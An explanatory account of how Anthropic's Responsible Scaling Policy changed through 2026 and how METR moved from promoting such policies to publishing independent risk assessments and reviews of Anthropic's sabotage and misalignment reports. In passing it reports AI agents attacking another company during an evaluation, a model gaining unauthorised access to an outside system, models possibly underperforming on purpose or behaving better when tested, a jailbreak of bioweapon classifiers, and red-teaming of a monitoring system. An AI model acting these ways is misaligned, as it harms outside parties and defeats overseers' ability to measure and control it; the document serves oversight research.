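On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered models that significantly helped teams to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May wording lowers the minimum damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

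The threshold for AI research caused the most difficulty. Under the February definition, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

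In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was dramatically speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. A model would also cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The July change makes some sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also lets AI take over much of the company's research without triggering the threshold, on which the compulsory external review depends. Later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

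The July version also reduced the group of employees who see a completely unredacted Risk Report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people. Anthropic had relied on its staff to object if the public version hid too much. The smaller group can still do this if it includes the employees who would notice excessive redactions.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped ARC Evals develop and pitch the original idea, began advising Anthropic about a year after its first policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. By February he was pushing for the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published the day version 3.0 came out, is his long personal explanation.

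In 2023, he had three goals for RSPs. He wanted them to push companies to work urgently on protections, since missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety would be embarrassing. He also wanted RSPs to let companies try out practices that governments could later require, and to help people agree on which abilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritised this work largely because of the policy, but Karnofsky thinks the policy did even more to coordinate the rest of the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep running costs low, other staff had to handle complaints about harmless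 requests the classifiers blocked, and partners selling Claude on their own platforms had to run them too. He doubts that all these people would have cooperated without a published goal, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

People dispute how well the defences work. A critic in the comments thought anyone could get past them with about ten hours' work, but his example was a chemical weapon, and Anthropic had announced protections only against biological ones. A member of the team behind that example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the hole had since been patched. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This lapse counts against Karnofsky's main success story, because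 he was proudest of the coordination across the company. But Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report, which is evidence in favour of those reports.

He considers the policy's record on security mixed. It led Anthropic to hire and build faster, and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But he worries that the company neglected duller measures that would have protected it against many more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was supposed to stop a skilled employee with authorised access.

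Karnofsky thought the policy failed at ASL-4. People at Anthropic generally understood that level to require protection against theft by states, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

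The prospect also put pressure on the risk assessments. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would require it to stop, at great cost and, Karnofsky thought, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities or that the protections were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of that, but admitting to the pressure is against the company's interest. The pressure is also easy to believe because Anthropic had difficulty that same month ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research.

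Karnofsky writes that when he was promoting RSPs, he already thought security against states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He expected companies to push back on anything impossible, and hoped everyone would "figure something out" if the deadline came early and there was no regulation. He did not expect the promises to become so hard to revise.

### The grey zone

The original plan assumed that a company could tell when its models became dangerous, and that its evidence would persuade others. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high.

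His example is biological weapons. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests the company could run, so in May 2025 it turned on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" and added that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

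A company in the grey zone can practically add classifiers, but pausing is harder. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on grey-zone evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its competitors would use the pause to raise money and hire people. He also thinks a company that looks likely to win the race has more credibility when it calls for everyone to slow down.

The conflicting biology trials of 2026 support Karnofsky's point that the evidence is ambiguous, but his conclusion about pausing is less well supported. ARC Evals had also expected some ambiguity, and wanted companies to err towards stopping. Karnofsky objects that a company gives up too much by stopping when nobody else does. Ambiguous evidence makes a lone pause less persuasive to outsiders without making the model any safer.

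### Was a pause ever the aim?

Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation was "not a core goal" of RSPs. This fits the hopes he expressed at the time in *We're Not Ready*, which presented RSPs as a way to build a coalition for regulation. ARC Evals expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and its escape clause allowed for competitors who wouldn't stop.

But in the 2023 documents, a pause was the main consequence of crossing a limit. ARC Evals hoped that promise would win over supporters of a moratorium, and Anthropic committed to being able to afford a pause. A pause can be essential to a policy even if its designers hope it never happens, just as a bank that has no wish to repossess houses would lend on very different terms if it never could.

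Karnofsky makes two stronger claims that fit the documents less well. He writes that getting careful companies to slow down unilaterally was never part of the model as he saw it. But in ARC Evals' post, a careful company facing careless ones had to slow down unless it met the escape clause's conditions. He also writes that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true of version 2, but ordinary competition would not have triggered the emergency clause in version 1.

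He does accept that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise, and that it is responsible for having done so.

### Staff who called the policy binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the critic who had questioned the jailbreak defences. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked them about what he saw as an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, they told him that any such understanding was vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. He considered version 3.0 a broken promise, though he exempted Karnofsky from this criticism because he had found his statements consistent.

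Most of this rests on Habryka's memory of private conversations, but he also quoted a public exchange with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replied that he had been responding to a complaint that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, not to the question of whether Anthropic might later change the policy. He had pointed out that the policy did make this clear, which was true of the text. He added that he had always said RSPs depended on becoming regulation, and that since this now looked very unlikely, a policy based on transparency made more sense.

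Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is unfair about the timing, since Anthropic kept its commitment for more than two years and published its reasons for ending it. But it is right that people who ask when a company will pause want to know how the company will behave in the future. An employee who answers by citing a policy document should mention that the board can rewrite it. Anthropic was still using the words "public commitment" in 2025.

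Habryka had also been telling Anthropic's staff for years that they could not protect the weights from states, and that the company would end up changing the requirement. By his account, they told him to defer to the company's head of security. He thinks their confidence misled people outside Anthropic, who argued for racing China assuming that American laboratories could keep their models from being stolen.

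### Did RSPs draw effort away from regulation?

Habryka also criticized three years of AI safety work more broadly. In 2023, he and others had wanted to persuade governments that AI was already advancing too fast, but most of the field's people and money, he wrote, went into conditional promises and the tests to support them. He concluded that no company or country had really committed to such promises, that the few who tried had regretted it, and that people should now campaign for laws that take effect immediately. Another participant still disagreed with much of this but conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had held up better than his own.

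Habryka's claim that nobody signed up is too strong. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable. But he is right that lawmakers have mostly left companies to set their own thresholds. Karnofsky agrees that no government has come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause under specific conditions. He thinks laws that require what companies already do are much easier to pass, and he notes that the requirement to "have an RSP-ish policy" is a large part of the most promising laws so far.

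It is harder to say what the same people would have achieved by campaigning for immediate limits. Defenders of RSPs replied that they had seen even less political interest in slowing AI down immediately than in rules based on evaluations. Habryka could answer that few people had tried to create that interest. Tests of dangerous abilities also have uses beyond RSPs, and ARC Evals was running them before it proposed any policy, so it would be wrong to count all of that work as effort spent on RSPs.

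### GovAI researchers change their minds

Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to version 3.0 as "rather negative". They worried most that removing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would cause a much weaker reaction than breaking the old promise, which would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators.

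Their view became more positive as they studied the details. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional anyway. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else, and they preferred the last option. Karnofsky had considered waiting to invoke the clause, but feared other companies would learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed.

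Williams and Freund particularly liked the Risk Reports, because no other leading company gave a structured explanation of why it was going ahead with its models, including internal ones. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to try to match any competitor's better protection at a similar cost.

They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, marks its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level. If the real obstacle is that companies can't act alone, they argued, Anthropic should also have been campaigning harder for regulation. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and left open whether the update would do more good than harm.

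Their argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but weaker if the promise made a pause even somewhat more likely or made staff work faster to avoid one. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from embarrassment and annoyed managers, and that the Roadmap will keep that pressure up with more realistic goals. He calls this an open question.

### The delay of November 2026

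On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, to improve its alignment and better protect its weights. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company had pushed back the model's training, while Johnson writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that it delayed the release. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

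In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards laws he would like to see. He still thinks pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the field to slow down.

The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having committed to it. It is also some evidence against his fear that slowing down alone would make Anthropic look deluded, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is much shorter than the years he thought ASL-4 might take, and OpenAI had already held back some of its own training in August. Under the 2023 policy, a pause would have lasted until Anthropic had specific protections in place, whereas this one will last until Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, which it plans to consider in January.

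## How METR's view of such policies changed

METR's emphasis began to shift more than a year before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. In 2023, the organisation focused mainly on what AI companies should promise, but by late 2026 it mainly wanted to find out and publish what was happening inside them. Some of the statements that show this change came from METR as an organisation, and others came from individual staff members, who sometimes went further.

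### Danger before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025, METR criticised the habit of concentrating safety tests just before a company releases a model to the public. It found this habit in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies and in its own past work.

An AI company can endanger the public with a model it never releases. Someone might steal the weights, or an employee might misuse the model. A model with goals its developer never intended might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, and it would suit AI too if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use.

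METR added that training is harder to undo than release, because a thief can still take the weights after the company stops using the model.

METR wanted companies to forecast what their future models could do and avoid building any that their protections couldn't handle. At the very least, it wanted them to test a model before using it widely inside the company. It also asked them to publish how they decide whether to scale up and to disclose the dangerous abilities they find, though not always immediately. Much stronger whistleblower protection would help the public trust that companies were following their policies.

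Much of this was already in the 2023 proposal. ARC Evals had wanted developers to have strong security before they built a model that could help with bioweapons, so METR was partly asking companies to return to the original idea. Its position on the public was newer. In 2023, ARC Evals wanted "key stakeholders" to be able to check that a company kept its commitments. In 2025, METR wrote that the public deserved to know how companies were reducing the risks they imposed on it, and that independent experts should scrutinise those measures.

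The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is good evidence for METR's argument. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation, so a check timed to a product launch would not have stopped them.

METR considered testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient, and did not want companies to give it up. It still does such tests itself, and published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

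### Painter on the limits of if-then commitments

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, gave his talk three weeks after the January statement, speaking partly for his team and partly for himself. He still thought company policies were an "elegant" way to use dangerous-capability tests, and he had seen the policies lead companies to hire security and safety staff. His team's draft goal for 2025 was to make the policies more rigorous.

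He worried that nobody was checking the tests, and that a company could publish pages of evaluations without any outside expert reading them closely. His colleague Luca Righetti had examined OpenAI's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, and Painter used this work to illustrate how a company's wording can mislead. One developer might report how a model did on various tasks, while another might give the model harder and harder tasks until it started to fail. Only the second has grounds to claim that it found a limit to the model's abilities, but the two can look much the same in a company's report.

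The distinction matters because developers were relying on what Painter called an "inability argument". They were claiming only that their models didn't have a dangerous ability yet, not that they had made it safe.

That argument was becoming harder to make. METR had designed RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that took researchers from leading laboratories about eight hours each. Models already did roughly as well as the researchers had in their first two hours. Tasks of this length take months to design, and Painter expected that models might soon master even these. If-then commitments need tests that current models fail and a dangerous model would pass, and METR was running out of them.

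He suggested that policies might use other triggers, such as reports of incidents or data on how people were using the models. He thought companies would eventually have to argue that monitoring, other controls or alignment made their models safe, and he expected this to be difficult.

Painter was right about the tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

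Security was a problem too. Painter explained that a model able to automate AI research might require security strong enough to stop a state, or arguments about control and alignment that might not yet be technically possible. People disagreed about whether a company could keep out a determined state at all, or for how long. This problem later led Karnofsky to give up on Anthropic's pause commitment.

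Painter also wanted clearer terms for backing out in an emergency. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he heard more questions about what a developer should do if dangerous models were already widely available elsewhere. The 2023 escape clause covered this case, and some companies had copied the idea, but nobody had settled what it required. It was unclear what would count as pressing for state intervention, or whether the company would have to tell the public exactly why the danger was so high and disclose much more than usual.

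His summary of the old clause was more demanding than the original. He described a company that would be open with the public as well as its employees, but ARC Evals had not required the company to tell the public.

### Barnes on testing before training

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, Beth Barnes argued more bluntly against relying on pre-release tests. She was METR's chief executive but was giving her own views, and called one of them "a bit of a hot take".

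She thought the best time to decide was before a company committed a huge amount of computing power to a new model. The company should look at its most capable existing model, estimate how far it is from each threshold, and work out which protections will be ready by when. From that, it can judge how much larger a model it could safely train. It should test again partway through training to check its forecast. A company that waits until the end of training may have a model above every threshold and no protections, when it has already spent a fortune on the model and its researchers all want to try it.

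She suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release. Outside experts can examine a released model and warn of any dangers, and the company can then withdraw it unless the weights have been published. If the company keeps the model to itself, it may build a more dangerous one before any outsider knows about the first. She did not want the gap between what companies had internally and what outsiders had examined to become "arbitrarily large".

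This is a strong argument if the main danger is that a company will lose control of its own models. It is weaker for bioweapons, because a user could do serious damage before anyone raised the alarm. ARC Evals had been firmest about holding back models that posed this danger. Withdrawing a product with paying customers is also harder than Barnes made it sound. Outsiders also don't need a public release if a company lets them examine its unreleased models, and METR later sought such access.

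Another reason Barnes wanted more than test scores was that a model might recognise one of METR's tests, conclude that OpenAI wouldn't want it to look dangerous, and do badly on purpose. OpenAI's o1 model wrote out long reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI kept most of that reasoning hidden. Barnes doubted that o1 was doing badly on purpose, but she argued that the test would give the same result whether the model was weak or was dangerous and hiding it.

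The problem Painter described was that evaluators needed harder tasks, but harder tasks don't help when a model fails on purpose. To detect this, an evaluator would have to read the model's reasoning and know whether training had taught the model to write reasoning that only looked innocent. Only the developer can provide that information.

### From promises to disclosure

On 27 June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as its "current views on information relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk". This piece is about what outsiders need to know about a company, whereas the 2023 post was mostly about what the company should commit to do.

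METR then began to examine more of the companies' own evidence. In October 2025, it published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with what OpenAI had done in response. Painter had called for this kind of peer review in February. Five days after publishing the OpenAI recommendations, METR published its first review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage.

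The next month, METR made risk assessment one of its main lines of work. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. An RSP covers only whether one developer's protections are good enough for its own models. Every company could satisfy its own policy while the industry as a whole remained dangerous, particularly if some policies were weak.

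METR announced this work three months before Anthropic published version 3.0, so it can't have been a response to that version dropping the pause commitment. METR also kept working on policies and released its comparison of twelve of them in December.

The first broad assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk from AI agents they were using internally, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

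On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR issued a statement on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It covered the questions an investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months for work including risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of companies' monitoring systems.

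### Painter's reaction to version 3

When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, Painter told *TIME* that the change was understandable, but he read it as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode". The phrase suggests that Anthropic no longer expected its safety work to keep up with all the work needed.

Painter's reaction is consistent with his talk a year earlier. He already knew that companies might be unable to reach the highest levels of security in time, and that many developers worried about pausing while dangerous models were available elsewhere. Version 3.0 also answers one of his questions about emergencies by requiring Anthropic to explain itself in a published report if it continues partly because its competitors are dangerous. But Painter had asked for better terms for an exception, and Anthropic went further by no longer promising to pause in an ordinary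 close race.

Painter was giving his own view of Anthropic's decision, and finding it understandable does not mean he approved of it. METR's list of announcements includes no statement from the organisation on version 3.0.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training to improve safety. People were discussing whether outside organisations could verify promises like these, judge companies' arguments that their models were safe, and audit whether companies followed their policies. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, thought this discussion was premature. She published her argument on her own blog and noted that she was not speaking for METR.

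An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise and there is an accepted way to test it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that claims about the risk of losing control of AI meet neither condition. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is uncertain, because AI might start to improve itself very quickly.

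She therefore wanted outsiders to produce much more evidence before concentrating on verification. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding inventive ways to test them. One example is a METR project from the following month. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. An auditor with a checklist might have confirmed only that the system existed and was switched on, and missed these weaknesses.

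Cotra also wanted investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they could. Rival companies find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, so they mostly learn from each other's publications, which are rarely detailed enough for anyone to copy a safety method and see whether it works. Scientists outside the companies know too little to contribute much to discussions of standards. She valued their views partly because they stand to gain far less than company employees if AI advances faster, but would suffer just as much from a catastrophe.

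Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If METR spent a month inside a company and published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether it had done the work well or had been too friendly to the company. Cotra accepted that outsiders would have to trust METR not to lie, but she didn't want them to have to trust its scientific judgement as well.

She admitted that METR had not fully met this standard. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in has an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish the prompts or code it used. She still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

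Cotra's argument works best for broad claims, such as that a company's model is aligned. Many narrower claims can be checked without better science. In 2025, for example, an auditor could have found that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers weren't running on its contractors' exchanges. An auditor could also check whether a company has really stopped a training run. Cotra agreed that verification was valuable, so the disagreement is about how much of it can start now.

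Cotra also did not think that publishing evidence would be enough. She wanted companies to keep slowing down on their own when safety required it, and thought a lasting solution would probably need shared technical standards that apply to every company, including internationally. In 2023, ARC Evals had hoped that companies would learn what good rules looked like by following their own policies. Three years later, Cotra thought people still lacked the basic facts needed to write those rules.

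### The October 2026 principles

Painter made a related point to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, this time as METR's president. He said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Two weeks later, on 14 October, METR set out its terms for working with AI companies in *Our approach to risk assessment*, which put into practice part of what Cotra had argued for.

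Under these principles, a developer can still remove confidential information from METR's reports, but METR asks for the right to tell readers about any removal and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR's earlier terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which METR began before the new arrangement.

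METR also needs much more access than it had as a tester of finished models. The day after METR published its principles, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also confirms that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, which is close to what Barnes had wanted in 2025.

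Under its new terms, METR publishes its overall conclusions about the risk, as much of the evidence as the developer allows, and a description of any important gaps. It applied these terms in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

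Readers of that assessment at least know roughly what they are missing. But they have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and Cotra had hoped to make that unnecessary. This may be hard to avoid, because good evidence about how much AI is speeding up a company's research is likely to include the methods its competitors would most like to have.

METR's principles offer no assurance that a company's models are safe, and the October assessment shows why that would be hard to give. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A safety certificate would have expressed more confidence than any of them had, and Anthropic could have shown it to customers and lawmakers, who might not have read the qualifications.

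### What changed and what stayed the same

The table compares ARC Evals' proposal with METR's present approach.

| Subject | ARC Evals in 2023 | METR in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool | A policy that the developer writes and publishes | A risk assessment that an outsider writes and publishes |
| Role of thresholds | Crossing one means that the developer needs stronger protections or must pause | Part of the evidence, along with what AI agents tend to do and whether anyone could detect and contain it |
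| Outsider's role | To criticise the policy and help check that the developer keeps to it | To investigate inside the company and publish evidence |
| What should follow a bad result | The developer pauses until its protections catch up | METR publishes its findings, and the public, governments and companies decide what to do |

The last row shows the biggest change. The 2023 proposal was meant to settle how a company would respond to an evaluation before anyone saw the result. A published assessment has no automatic consequence. If METR found that a company was close to losing control of its models, the company would face bad publicity and perhaps a new law, but it wouldn't be breaking a promise to METR by continuing. The older approach didn't guarantee a consequence either, since companies could rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did. But a company that had promised to pause at least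 had to break or withdraw its promise in public.

METR has some reason to think that evidence must come first. A promise to stop at a threshold does little good if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and Painter and Barnes had both explained why this was becoming harder to tell. Better evidence could also make future if-then commitments more useful.

METR's view has changed less than it might seem. ARC Evals was testing models before it proposed any policy, and METR still tests them. By October 2023, ARC Evals had written that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it had always wanted outsiders to be able to check on companies. METR now puts less weight on companies' promises partly because of doubts it had from the beginning.

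In late 2026, METR described RSPs as an approach it had "previously" prototyped and that many developers had since adopted. It said its mission was to discover and publish evidence about AI's abilities, its risks and how well protections work. But METR hasn't renounced RSPs, and its *Careers* page still lists helping to propose frontier safety policies among its contributions.

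## METR as reviewer of Anthropic's risk assessments

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, METR had no formal role in checking the company's work. In an online discussion of the new version, an Anthropic employee defended the lack of outside audits by saying they knew of no organisation able to carry one out. A METR employee replied that this gave a misleading impression. METR was short of staff and could not promise every leading laboratory a thorough evaluation at short notice, but the METR employee thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

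The same comment described what would happen "if we had a formalized evaluation/auditing relationship with a lab", so METR evidently didn't have one. It had been trying to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the labs and would speak up if anything alarming happened. The commenter also suggested less demanding kinds of oversight, such as having a METR employee work inside a company and observe it. Two years later, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace.

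In between, METR began to review Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its own models. In these reviews, METR criticises the case Anthropic has written rather than building its own from scratch.

| Review | What METR saw | Terms and redactions | Where METR agreed | Where METR disagreed or had doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and answers from staff | Anthropic kept a small part of its own report private; METR commented on those cuts | Sabotage risk was very low | The methods would not be enough for models able to subvert tests |
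| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other private material | Anthropic kept five passages of its own report private | Sabotage risk was low | The model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence |
| Automated R&D, February Risk Report, May 2026 | The report and private material | Not stated in METR's summary | Risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
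| Misalignment, August Risk Report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | Risk was low | Limited abilities were the main reason, and the case against misalignment was inadequate |
| Automated R&D, August Risk Report, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had | Risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

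Some of METR's earlier agreements with AI companies required it to submit reports for approval, as METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

### The reviews before August 2026

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk assessment as practice for requirements that its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 as very low but not negligible. Karnofsky was one of its four authors, and Hubinger was one of its two internal reviewers.

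For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions. It asked for specific assurances about the models, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. One follow-up helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

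METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Part of the argument was that the models were not very different from earlier ones. Anthropic told METR how much effective compute had grown between them, a figure unavailable to the public, but METR had to take many other answers on trust. It said its methods would not be reliable if a company were trying to game the review.

In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March revision. This time it could also draw on its own work, and the full text of the first review (METR, 2026) lists its measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, along with early results from tests METR had not yet released. METR found the risk low but wanted a deeper analysis. It was concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised that it was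 being tested, and that misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this one. Anthropic found the missing set of transcripts in August, while preparing material to share with METR.

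The incident is weak evidence of sabotage, because the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. But METR could not have considered the incident in March because Anthropic didn't know about it, and any review of a company's own evidence can miss what the company hasn't found. The request for transcripts also revealed something that Anthropic's own investigation had missed, before METR had read any of them.

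METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

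The more basic problem was that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research. AI could greatly speed up this research before it could do all of it, and METR thought this could also contribute to a catastrophe. It recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would show progress earlier.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The lack of such reports is reassuring only for a model that many people have already used, so no one could have relied on it when deciding whether to release the model.

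As in March, METR published one review of the report it first received and another that covered Anthropic's planned changes. In May it recommended that readers use the first review, so its criticism of the original survey stays on the record even if Anthropic corrects the report.

### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

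In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to cause harm unnoticed. It then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it had trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour.

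The last layer was protection against a model that did have harmful aims. Anthropic expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered, but called this only "somewhat likely" for a model whose misalignment was both hidden and pervasive. Anthropic listed several ways the whole argument could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It also included Claude's review of the argument.

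On 20 October, three METR staff members, including Jurkovic and Barnes, published their response. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

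The reviewers therefore accepted the verdict largely because of the first layer, an inability argument that will get weaker as models improve. Painter had said in 2025 that this kind of argument was becoming harder to make. According to METR, Anthropic did not yet have a convincing case based on alignment or safeguards to replace it. The report's reasoning could fail for a more capable later model even if Anthropic's training and monitoring did not change.

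Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk is worth little if the company would probably have reached it either way.

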